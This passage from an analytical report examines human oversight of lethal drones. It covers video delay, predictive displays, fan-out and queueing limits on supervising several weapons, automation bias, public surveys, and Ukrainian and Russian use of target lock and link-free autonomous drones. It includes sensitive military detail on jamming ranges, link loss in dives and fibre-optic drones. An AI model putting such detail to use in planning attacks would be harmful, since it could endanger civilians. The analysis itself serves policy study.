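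Delay leaves the picture sharp but out of date, so an operator may correctly identify a truck and miss a bus that has since pulled up beside it. Chen, Haas and colleagues noted in 2006 that researchers had mostly studied how delay affects steering and handling rather than perception. The experiments therefore provide much less evidence about this error than about steering errors such as missed lanes and cones.

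### Predictive displays

A predictive display estimates the machine's current position from its last known position, its speed and sometimes the commands already sent. It usually draws the estimate over the delayed video. The operator can then steer by the estimated current position instead of the old one shown in the video.

Musicant and colleagues summarise several earlier tests. In a 2016 simulation by Brudnak, with just five runs per condition, a delay of 500 milliseconds reduced a ground vehicle's speed by 30% and increased its deviation from the path by 148%. With a predictive display, speed was 9% lower and deviation 60% higher than without delay. Dybvik and colleagues (2021) had 57 people steer a real vehicle into a marked spot with a delay of 700 milliseconds, and a predictive display improved their performance by 20%. Davis and colleagues (2010) tested ten drivers, also at 700 milliseconds,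 and found that a predictive display helped with both fixed and varying delays.

At 150 milliseconds, by contrast, Musicant and colleagues found no overall benefit from the predictive display. In one left-turn task, drivers with the display braked more than twice as hard as drivers with a 50-millisecond delay. Prediction seems to help mainly when the delay is long enough to cause trouble. *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* reports a similar result for a surgical robot, with prediction cutting task time by 2% at 5 milliseconds and 14% at 900. Even with prediction, surgery-style tasks took longer at 900 milliseconds than at 600 without it.

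These displays predict only the machine's own movement, so the rest of the picture is still delayed. In the students' driving test, a black shape extending from the car marked its estimated position, so the drivers could tell the estimate from the video. A bus arriving beside the truck would still appear only after the full delay. The pilot might even be slower to notice it, because a drone that seems to respond at once makes the video seem live.

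Generative video models could in principle use delayed video to draw the whole scene as it should look now. In *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) gave five off-the-shelf models clips of simulated driving and had them generate the next eight frames, about half a second. None combined low error, stable predictions and real-time speed, and one drifted toward a generic scene. Better models may solve those problems, but they would still have no information about a person who stepped into view after the last frame they received. Because their output would look like camera footage, an operator deciding whether to attack would need to see which parts of the image the camera recorded, and when.

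### Letting the machine steer

Another remedy is to let the machine make the quick corrections itself. The person sets a waypoint or a short path, and the machine uses its own sensors to follow it. *Vehicle Teleoperation* tested a version of this with 18 volunteers in a simulator, sending the vehicle a series of positions and headings to reach instead of steering commands. *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* describes an indoor drone whose designers also considered possible delays above 0.3 seconds when they chose how people would control it.

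The model of over-correction suggests how much could be gained by letting the machine correct itself. With half a second of delay, k can't exceed about 3 per second without the swings growing. If the machine corrects itself with a delay of 20 milliseconds, the limit is about 79 per second, 25 times higher, though in practice motors and inertia will set a lower limit. An order to fly to a certain point also remains usable if it arrives a second late, whereas an order to turn left may not.

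Shared steering leaves the operator more time to look at the scene. But it removes the need for smooth video, so a designer short of link capacity may send only occasional photographs. The operator would then know where the drone was going but little about what it passed on the way. With target lock, the operator's knowledge of the target may end with the last picture before the link drops.

### From the laboratory to combat

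Real links can be slower than the simulated ones. In *Design, Implementation, and Empirical Validation of a Framework for Remote Car Driving*, video from a car took an average of 563 to 648 milliseconds to arrive over a commercial mobile network, and the slowest joystick command took 345 milliseconds. A direct radio link to a nearby drone can be much faster, so the laboratory delays are closer to those an FPV team would face than to those of a distant headquarters.

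Speed matters as much as delay. Ji, Avedisov and colleagues (2024) combine the two in a single scaled delay and show that the curvature of the path matters too. In 150 milliseconds, a car at 36 km/h travels 1.5 metres, while a drone diving at 90 km/h travels 3.75 metres. A delay that students tolerate in city traffic may therefore make a drone miss.

Simulators probably also overstate how well an operator would perform with a real vehicle. In *An Open-source Hardware/Software Architecture and Supporting Simulation Environment* (2024), a pilot flew the same first-person-view tasks with a real quadcopter and with a simulated copy that had no video delay. The real quadcopter took 110 seconds in the quickest task and 233 in the slowest, and the copy was easier to control when the task involved more sideways movement. The paper attributes part of the real quadcopter's extra time to video delay,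 but real air and hardware may also have contributed.

Military pilots have more practice than students, which should help up to a point. Self-described gamers gained almost twice as much from Dybvik's predictive display as other people. Lim and colleagues found that driving experience made a difference at short delays, but not at delays long enough that drivers lost control. Good pilots can therefore extend the usable range of a link, but probably not by much.

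Working conditions can cancel the benefit of practice. In a US Army demonstration that Chen, Haas and colleagues describe, operators controlled robotic vehicles from a moving command vehicle. Every task became harder, and finding targets became almost impossible. The operators also over-steered when their own vehicle turned one way and the robot had to turn the other.

No one in these experiments had to break off an attack. The closest test was the pedestrian crossings in the students' city drive, which took about as long with a delay of 150 milliseconds as with 50. Those drivers expected pedestrians and had no reason to keep going. A pilot in the last seconds of a dive has to notice something unexpected in a poor picture, and may be under fire and unwilling to waste the drone.

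## Experiments on supervising many weapons at once

A pilot steering one drone through a dive cannot attend to another. When drones can follow waypoints and search for targets by themselves, one person can supervise several. The number depends on how often the person has to intervene with each drone and how long each intervention takes.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can direct before performance falls. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine performs acceptably while its operator attends to something else. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then takes to understand the machine's situation and give it new instructions. The equation is usually written as

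FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drone can search acceptably for 60 seconds unattended and then needs 15 seconds of attention. During those 60 seconds the operator can attend to four other drones for 15 seconds each, so the fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. A drone that someone steers by hand has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about one.

Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is thinking, and nobody can see which robot an operator is thinking about. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measured fan-out and how long the robots stayed active, then used the equation to calculate interaction effort. According to Olsen and Goodrich, one way to measure fan-out is to give a person more robots than they can use and count at intervals how many are working effectively.

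A longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can ignore a slower robot for longer because it takes more time to reach the next obstacle, but it also takes more time to reach its goal. A robot that accepts instructions as statements in formal logic might run for a long time unattended, but writing the statements could take so long that the operator would manage fewer robots than before. They also compare communication delay to neglect, since in both cases the robot has to act without new instructions. Waypoints and shared steering, which help an operator cope with delay, therefore also raise fan-out.

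With weapons, the fan-out depends heavily on what "acceptably" means. Suppose a drone can fly a search pattern safely for ten minutes and then needs 15 seconds of attention. The fan-out is 600/15 + 1 = 41, so one person might keep 41 drones in the air. Over a village, however, the operator may want to check what is near each drone's target every 30 seconds or so. If a check takes 15 seconds, the fan-out is 30/15 + 1 = 3, and the same person could supervise the attacks of only three drones.

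### Waiting times

The equation assumes that the drones need help one after another. In practice two may need it at once, and one of them has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add a waiting time, WT:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A standard queueing calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the two times still average 60 and 15 seconds but vary randomly (exponentially, a common assumption about breakdowns). The table gives how long a drone waits for the operator on average, and the fan-out with that wait included in the equation.

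| Drones | Average wait | Resulting fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 seconds | 3.7 |
| 4 | 12 seconds | 3.2 |
| 5 | 19 seconds | 2.8 |

With five drones, the waits are so long that the operator can properly handle fewer than three. Four are still slightly too many, but three are manageable. The original answer of five also left the operator no time to rest or look at the wider situation. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

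A drone also waits when the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this to a loss of situation awareness, the operator's understanding of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. If such lapses add 20 seconds to the average wait with three drones, the fan-out drops from 3.7 to 2.4.

The experiment had 12 participants, nine of them serving officers or in officer training. Each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves, but the operator had to change the plan when threats or targets changed. This happened 7 times in the easier half-hour session and 13 times in the harder one. The participants were divided into four groups of three, and each group used a different version of the control screen. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the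 operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Unnoticed problems caused much more waiting than queues did, an average of 264 seconds compared with 35, though the times varied greatly between sessions. Typical lapses were forgetting to fire at a target or letting an aircraft fly into a threat area. In the harder session, counting all the waits lowered the calculated capacity by 36% for the screen with the veto and by up to 67% for the others. Automatic firing had taken over most of the operators' routine work, but they still overlooked aircraft that needed a new plan.

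These percentages are rough because each version had only three participants, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other tasks. They present the equation as an upper limit on how many aircraft one person can control, not as a prediction.

### One person and a hundred robots

OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme, tested much larger numbers of robots as swarms in mock towns on US Army training grounds. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes emphatically that one person can, based on evidence from the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

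The swarm consisted of small commercial drones and ground robots. The main shifts used roughly 80 to 90 real ones and at least 30 simulated ones. Their mission was to scout the town, find a "high-value target" and secure it. Printed markers stood for buildings, civilians, enemy fighters and bombs. When a robot's camera read a marker, the software looked up the marker's meaning and triggered the corresponding response. Some enemy markers could disable robots by radio, and many robots were disabled this way.

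The commander sat in a building out of sight of the swarm, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander mostly chose tactics, such as "surveil" for a particular building. Software could then pick suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. The team had also prepared a mission plan, which the commander could start in stages. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it. She also says that one person could not drive that many vehicles individually.

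"Supervise" therefore meant directing groups and dealing with exceptions. If the commander had looked at each of 100 robots for five seconds, one round would have taken more than eight minutes, and the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Because of the markers, nobody had to decide whether a figure in a doorway was a fighter or a resident, which is the hardest part of an attack.

### How hard the commanders worked

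Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. About every ten minutes, they also asked the commander to rate their own workload, stress and fatigue. Over 12 shifts, about 3% of usable estimates (377 of 12,181) were above the threshold for overload.

The overload was concentrated in the busiest periods. During a 35-minute demonstration for important visitors, the commander launched as many robots as possible at once, and overload made up 16% of the estimates, compared with less than 5% afterwards. Finding out what the swarm was doing could be as demanding as giving it orders. The longest unbroken overload lasted three and a half minutes and came soon after the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active, how many the markers had disabled and how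 many needed new batteries.

Many of the orders dealt with congestion. When dozens of robots launched together, many were blocked, and the commander had to nudge or redirect those that couldn't free themselves. Olsen and Goodrich had expected this problem, noting that robots starting in the same corner get in each other's way, which limits how many are useful no matter how capable the operator is.

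The robots also lost contact when they had no line of sight to the base station of their cellular network. On a day of strong gusts, the network needed repeated restarts during the first hour and a half of a two-hour shift, and every robot had to be restarted each time. The control software also crashed just as the commander was preparing to send up two drones to test the wind. The study assumed that a commander near the battle would have a reliable link with little delay, which is optimistic where an enemy is jamming communications.

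The 3% figure has a major weakness because visual workload wasn't measured. An eye tracker wouldn't fit with the headset, so the researchers used an average from a model of a different task. One of the two commanders later said that vision had contributed most to the workload, at 35%. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so an ordinary soldier with a short course would probably find it harder to use.

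The figure of "one person, 100 robots" also leaves out the team around the commander, so an army that used it to plan staffing would have far too few people. Besides the commander, people changed batteries, watched for accidents, ran the software that passed on orders and walked through the launch area to revive disabled drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of field experiments under the same programme, divides the human team into five roles. The "swarm commander" sets objectives and changes the plan but does not directly command the swarm, which has a separate operator.

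*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes an experiment on swarms whose size changes during a mission as robots fail or are reassigned. One hypothesis is that workload stays high for a while after a swarm shrinks. Another is that people cope better with small increases than with large jumps. If the first is right, jamming that removes half a swarm would not immediately make the operator's job easier, and working out which drones are missing might add to the workload. Fan-out is a single number for a steady state, so it can't describe these effects.

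### Trusting the machine's advice

None of this shows how good the supervisor's decisions are. Military researchers were already concerned two decades ago about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, notably among the crews of Patriot air-defence missiles. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, cite a 2004 paper by Cummings when they warn that time pressure may make human oversight of military AI "more formal than meaningful".

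In the 2008 experiment with four aircraft, an aid harmed supervision even though operators were trying hard. One version of the screen highlighted periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once, and suggested changes to the schedule. Each suggestion solved one conflict but sometimes created another, and operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule. In the harder session, they took significantly longer to notice problems than people using the version that fired automatically, and their queues were longer. The aid was primitive by present standards, but a modern one that keeps offering improvements could absorb an operator's attention in the same way.

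*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports what is probably the largest experiment on automation bias in national security. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and gave an identification task to representative samples totaling 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants could get help from a decision aid. The researchers varied whether the aid was a human or an AI, and whether they described it as highly competent or less so.

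People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the description of the aid also made a difference. An introductory course could therefore make a sceptical recruit more inclined to accept whatever the screen shows, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

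Soldiers may judge AI better than the public does. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that people at the United States Military Academy at West Point have better calibrated views of AI than the general public and are less susceptible to automation bias. The paper concludes that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce the bias. That is plausible, but the Academy also selects its students, so an experiment that trained some people and not others would give stronger evidence than this comparison.

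Besides the risk of automation bias, *What is Human in Judgment?* warns that senior commanders may decide how much a unit relies on a system, leaving the individual operator little say. An operator whose superiors expect fifty approvals an hour may approve quickly without trusting the machine. The paper suggests studying this with experiments on whole teams.

### Whether a person examines each attack

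Suppose software proposes an attack every 20 seconds and a proper check takes 30 seconds. In an hour the operator receives 180 proposals and can check 120. The other 60 are still waiting, so a new proposal will wait half an hour for its turn. By then the target may have moved or a bus may have arrived. The operator can let the queue grow, or reject or approve proposals without checking them.

Faster communications don't solve this. Even CODE's 50 kbit/s link delivers small photographs faster than an operator can examine them. At five seconds per photograph, the operator would examine fewer than two in five.

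The effect of overloading an operator depends on the kind of control. If each attack needs approval, overload mainly delays attacks, unless the operator starts approving proposals without reading them. If attacks go ahead unless someone vetoes them, the ones the operator doesn't reach go ahead unexamined, just as they would if the link had failed. Suppose five attacks come up for veto in the same 30 seconds and each takes 15 seconds to check. The operator can check two, and the other three go ahead whether or not they are mistakes.

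Even an operator with enough time may not check properly, and their record may not reveal it. The expected number of mistaken attacks that get through is

mistakes = n × e × (1 − c)

where n is the number of proposals, e the share that are wrong and c the share of wrong ones the operator catches. If the software proposes 200 attacks and 2% are wrong, an operator who catches 90% of the errors lets through an average of 0.4. One who catches a quarter lets through three. But someone who approves everything without looking is still right 98% of the time. Commanders who see only the overall success rate could easily mistake this person for a careful supervisor.

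An experiment could measure c by inserting known errors into a stream of proposals and counting how many the operator stops. It would also have to count the correct attacks the operator blocks, because an operator who rejects everything stops every error. Among the studies of many machines, Adams and colleagues measured workload and described the mission's progress, and Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting, but neither measured c. Horowitz and Kahn studied errors of judgement, but their participants were ordinary adults doing an identification task without also running a swarm.

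A person who approves attacks cannot examine each one if proposals arrive faster than they can check them. Even at a slower rate, the evidence on automation bias suggests they might not always do so. A commander who wants each attack examined has to limit the rate of proposals or add operators, and should test the operators by planting errors in the proposals.

### How much control people want

Surveys instead measure how much control people think there should be. Jungherr and colleagues commissioned one in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

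Three of the uses, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, did not directly involve lethal force. The lethal ones were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average and the automatic defence system lowest.

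Although it came last, its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale is 4. The paper gives it as 3.5, but that would put the British average above the middle.) Jungherr and colleagues asked about a defensive system, and they expect an offensive one to meet more principled opposition.

The survey provides limited evidence about supervision. None of the six uses was a weapon that attacks by itself while a person watches and can veto the attack, so the answers don't show whether people would accept a veto in place of approval. The uses also differed in more than their level of automation, so someone may feel differently about identifying targets for a future air strike and destroying units on a battlefield for reasons unrelated to who decides.

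General opinions about AI mattered most for support. On the seven-point scale, each additional point of belief in AI's benefits was associated with 0.45 more support for the six uses taken together, and each additional point of hawkishness with 0.17 more. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to overall support, though it clearly lowered support for the automatic defence system. People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought other countries would use it anyway.

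Opinion surveys can show whether the public favours human approval or is relaxed about automatic weapons, but not whether operators catch mistakes or the weapons identify targets correctly. Most respondents have never supervised a drone, and their answers seem to depend a good deal on their views of AI in everyday life.

There is much less evidence on what soldiers and officers want. The West Point comparison concerns how people judge and use a machine's advice, and someone can do that well while wanting more or less control than the rules give them. Officers at different echelons might also want different things. A company commander short of pilots has reason to welcome drones that need little attention, while a general who will answer for a mistaken strike may prefer to keep approval at headquarters. The nine-country survey can't settle this, and it left out Ukraine and Russia, where many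 people have direct experience of drone warfare.

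## Infantry and drone units in Ukraine

Infantry and drone units in Ukraine have tried degrees of control ranging from steering a weapon by hand to launching one with no radio. Steering by hand was still the norm in 2024, when Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 with AI functions, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with drone makers.

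| Weapon | What the person sees | What the person decides | Who can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV drone | Live video until the link fails | The target and every turn | The pilot, while the link holds |
| Fibre-optic drone | Live video, usually until impact | The target and every turn | The pilot, unless the cable breaks |
| Drone with target lock | Live video until the link fails | The target | The pilot until the link fails, then nobody |
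| Armed ground robot | Live video from near the ground | The route, the target and when to fire | The operator, while the link holds |
| Drone sent to an area with no link | Nothing after launch | The area and the type of target | Nobody after launch |

### Steering by radio

An FPV pilot typically works from a trench or cellar several kilometres from the target but can still notice things that were not in the orders. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who said he saw only drones on the battlefield and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. A soldier can surrender to a drone only if someone is watching the video and can still turn the drone away.

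The pilot has more time to look at a moving vehicle when the drone approaches from behind. A drone flying at 90 km/h takes 18 seconds to catch a truck driving at 50 km/h from 200 metres behind, but only five seconds to reach it head-on from the same distance.

CSIS also lists signal delays of two to three seconds as a difficulty for pilots. The figure probably refers to relayed or badly disturbed links, because operators generally stop steering continuously when the delay exceeds about a second.

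### Why links fail near the target

Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that have a range of about 200 or 300 metres, according to CSIS. A drone diving at 90 km/h crosses that distance in 8 to 12 seconds. The pilot may therefore see the target clearly when choosing it but lose the video before a civilian walks up to it. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces at the time, said Ukrainian jamming also frequently interfered with Ukraine's own drones.

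Terrain can cut the link without any jamming. If trees 15 metres tall stand just in front of the target and the pilot's antenna is low and far away, a drone diving at 30 degrees drops below the treetops about 30 metres before impact, or 1.2 seconds at 90 km/h. A pilot can hardly react to anything new in that time, so the trees mainly reduce accuracy. A jammer that cuts the link for the last ten seconds also prevents the pilot from changing their mind about the attack.

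Low altitude weakens the signal even over open fields. As the drone descends, the radio wave that reaches it directly and the one that bounces off the ground increasingly cancel each other. At long range, the received power is roughly proportional to the square of the drone's height, so descending from 50 metres to 5 makes the signal about 100 times weaker. A link that carried video well at 50 metres may be too weak to carry it at 5.

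A second drone can hover above the trees and relay the pilot's signal to the attacking drone. If the relay is one kilometre from the attacking drone and the pilot is eight kilometres away, the relay's signal arrives 64 times stronger than the pilot's would in open space. This helps when hills or low altitude block the pilot's signal, and helps somewhat against jamming. In 2025 Russia began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Anyone who controls a weapon by satellite depends on the satellites' owner. Russian troops relied more on mesh networks after SpaceX cut off their unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026.

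Satellite-linked drones, such as Ukraine's long-range Hornet, can lose their link in a steep dive. An antenna on top of the drone faces straight up in level flight, but in a 60-degree dive it tilts forward and points only 30 degrees above the horizon. If it covers 50 degrees to each side (an illustrative value), it loses every satellite overhead and behind. The terminal may connect to another satellite ahead, but it must do so in the last seconds, as trees and buildings begin to block the low part of the sky. A shallower dive keeps the link longer but gives defenders more time to shoot.

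### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it. The cable carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Russia was the first to use these drones on a large scale. Jammers have no effect on the cable, and the enemy can't find the pilot by listening for radio signals. Light takes about 0.1 milliseconds to travel through 20 kilometres of fibre, so nearly all the delay comes from the camera and screen.

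The pilot also keeps a clear picture when the drone is behind a hill or at ground level. A fibre-optic drone can land beside a road and wait, which lets the pilot watch a vehicle approach, ask a superior about it and let it pass. This is probably the best arrangement any small unit in Ukraine has for judging a single target.

But the cable has drawbacks. Ordinary coated fibre weighs about 70 grams per kilometre, so 20 kilometres weigh 1.4 kilograms without the reel, and the drone must carry that instead of explosives or a bigger battery. The cable's length limits the drone's range. The cable can catch on branches or power lines, and a pilot who circles too tightly may cut it with the drone's own propellers. If it breaks, the pilot loses both video and steering. After the flight, the cable remains on the ground, where it may lead the enemy back to the launch site.

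Fibre doesn't make pilots any less scarce either, since each drone still needs its own.

### Target lock in use

Target lock lets a drone fly the last stretch to its target by itself if it loses its link to the operator. Russia introduced machine vision on its Lancet-3 attack drone in the second half of 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated drones with similar software in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Both armies now use target lock routinely.

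CSIS describes VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems. The pilot enters a code before the mission, and an enemy who captures the drone can't use the targeting function without it. The pilot then flies to the area by live video. The screen shows how strong the interference is and, in one corner, an enlarged view to help identify the target. Once the pilot has locked on, the drone can follow a vehicle moving at up to 80 km/h.

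A longer lock range lets the pilot choose a target from outside the jammed area, but it also lengthens the time the drone flies without the pilot's control. In tests by Ukraine's defence ministry in September 2026, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. If a drone locks on at 500 metres, flies at 90 km/h and meets jamming over the last 300 metres, the pilot has eight seconds to cancel the attack, and nobody can cancel it during the final 12. A bus travelling at 36 km/h covers 120 metres in 12 seconds, so one that was well outside the last image the pilot saw could reach the target before the drone does.

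CSIS found that the range of target recognition had increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and two kilometres in good conditions. Locking on from two kilometres would give the same drone a flight of 80 seconds, most of it outside the small jammers' range. The pilot could watch and cancel the attack during that time, unless a larger jammer or a hill interrupted the video first. But the target is smaller on the screen at two kilometres, so the pilot has to rely more on the software's label. ZIR, another Ukrainian system, can label infantry, minivans, trucks and civilian cars, but a label based on a vehicle's appearance doesn't show who is inside.

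Accuracy is another limit. The soldiers CSIS interviewed expected a drone with target lock to strike within a "reasonable radius", meaning somewhere on a tank or trench. That may be accurate enough to hit a tank, but it may also endanger people standing next to it.

Training takes between 30 minutes and a day, down from many hours of flying practice, so many more soldiers can use the weapon. Learning to operate the target lock doesn't teach them to recognise a decoy or an ambulance in poor video, but units could use the time saved on flying lessons to teach this.

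It is hard for outside observers to tell whether a person or a computer steered a drone in its last seconds of flight. A Lancet operator described an aid called "Ira" that "takes over and does the job" during the final approach. But CSIS's 2026 study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian specialists who studied a video of a Lancet hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone thought a person had probably steered the Lancet to the end.

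### Armed ground robots

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. Some robots cleared mines and others fired machine guns. The surviving machines returned behind Ukrainian lines. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation, although people steered the robots remotely and stayed involved in the decisions throughout. The attack probably needed about as many operators as there were machines moving at once.

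A robot's operator sees the battlefield from roughly knee or waist height, so grass, rubble or a rise in the ground can hide a person a few metres away. The robot's low antenna also weakens its signal. By the height rule above, an antenna one metre up receives a signal about 2,500 times weaker than that of a drone flying 50 metres up at the same distance from the transmitter.

On the other hand, a ground robot can halt and hold its fire if the video freezes. The unit may lose the robot, but by halting, the robot avoids completing an attack its operator can no longer see. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to give ground robots autonomous navigation, so in 2025 these robots, which had the worst communications links, were also among the machines that depended on them most.

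### What the hit rates count

Armies buy target lock because they expect more hits. In 2024 Reuters quoted an official of Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology agency, who put the hit rate at 30 to 50% for most FPV units and as low as 10% for new pilots. He predicted a rate of about 80% with AI. In early 2025 Watling and Reynolds of RUSI, a London think tank, wrote in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets.

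| Date | Who supplied the figure | Claim | Percentage or multiple of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Ukrainian official, to Reuters | 30–50% for most units, 10% for some new pilots | FPV attacks; he gave no count |
| 2025 | RUSI's researchers | 20–40% reach the target | FPV drones |
| 2025 | Operators, to CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for the best pilots | FPV missions |
| 2025 | CSIS, from its interviews | 10–20% without autonomous navigation, 70–80% with it | "Target engagements" |
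| September 2026 | Ukraine's defence ministry | Ten times as many successful AI-guided strikes as at the start of the year | No denominator |
| 2026 | The Fourth Law, a manufacturer | Two to five times the hit rate | The customer's earlier hit rate |

The operators' estimates are at least consistent with another CSIS finding, that one or two autonomous drones could achieve what had taken eight or nine. At a hit rate of 12%, a unit needs about eight drones per hit on average, and at 75% it needs 1.3. However, CSIS also says that autonomous navigation makes success three to four times more likely, while its percentages imply a range of 3.5 to 8 times.

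Part of the apparent gain may come from a change in how people calculate the hit rate. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, of which 50 get within sight of a target and 15 hit it. The hit rate is 15% per launch and 30% per final approach. With target lock, 40 of the 50 hit. Someone who compares the old rate per launch with the new rate per approach would report a rise from 15% to 80%, more than fivefold, although the number of hits rose less than threefold.

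If the ministry counted correctly, the tenfold increase in hits is good evidence that use of AI-guided attacks has grown quickly, but it does not measure the hit rate. Ukrainian units would get ten times as many hits with no improvement in accuracy if they made ten times as many AI-guided attacks in September as in January.

The Fourth Law sells a target-lock module that starts at $150 and adds 10 to 20% to the price of a drone. Even if the module only doubled the hit rate and added the full 20%, the cost per hit would fall by 40%. An army short of money would therefore buy it even if the company's best figures were exaggerated.

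None of these numbers measures mistaken attacks. If a pilot mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle and the drone hits it, the strike counts as a success unless someone checks the video later. When a drone locked onto its target is within a jammer's range, there may be no video of the impact.

### Drones that search without a link

Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist, separates three functions that people often combine under "AI drone": recognising objects, choosing one to attack, and steering into it. In tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*, he says that recognition is commonplace and that both sides already use automatic steering. He says that by June 2026 both armies were in the early stages of testing target choice in combat.

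Russia's V2U is the clearest earlier example. The first V2Us that Beskrestnov examined had a modem, so an operator could fly them over the mobile phone network like FPV drones. In September 2025 he reported a third captured V2U without a modem, according to Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026). The drone apparently finds its way by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Beskrestnov thought it could fly along a road or railway searching for targets, and wrote that such drones had attacked crowds at a market.

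A missing modem is good evidence that nobody could call the drone back, but weaker evidence of what the software was programmed to detect. The Russians may have programmed the market as a destination, the software may have misidentified stalls or cars as military targets, or it may have been programmed to detect people. These would be different failures of control, though the attackers might not consider the first or third a failure at all.

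CSIS concluded in 2026 that the V2U was probably fully autonomous. It cited the missing radio, the onboard computer and the drones' behaviour, including groups that seemed to coordinate by visual markings. It called this "functional independence" at the front, which it distinguished from comprehensive autonomy. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, from March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS had still considered full autonomy far from deployment.

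Ukraine may have tried such weapons earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), following a report in New Scientist, describes a test two years before in which a manufacturer's ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. The claim comes from the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and the government has not confirmed it, according to a second Small Wars Journal article (2026). Under such an instruction, people control only where and when the drones attack, so whoever launches them has to be sure that no civilians or friendly soldiers are there.

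Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that in recent tests in occupied Crimea, fully autonomous drones attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians, according to the Ukrainian outlet Censor.net in *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*. A drone without a communications link can't send back a picture of what it hit. Unless another aircraft was watching, Ukrainian officers would have had to establish the results afterwards, in territory that Russia controls.

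The Hornet is harder to classify. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes said Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets toward a rough target area more than 160 kilometres away and use AI to direct them onto military targets (quoted in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). It is unclear from his description whether an operator approves each target over the satellite link. Ukraine's defence ministry says a human decides on each use of AI guidance, but that could mean approving a strike on a particular truck or approving the launch.

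### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

Zaporizhzhia is a large city close to the front. Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing autonomous drones there since May, mainly the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone. Ukrainian interceptor drones first shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). On 3 July Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, warned that ordinary drone detectors might miss the AI-controlled drones. According to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, Beskrestnov had examined a Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer, an arrangement he had previously seen only in the V2U, and called it a bad sign.

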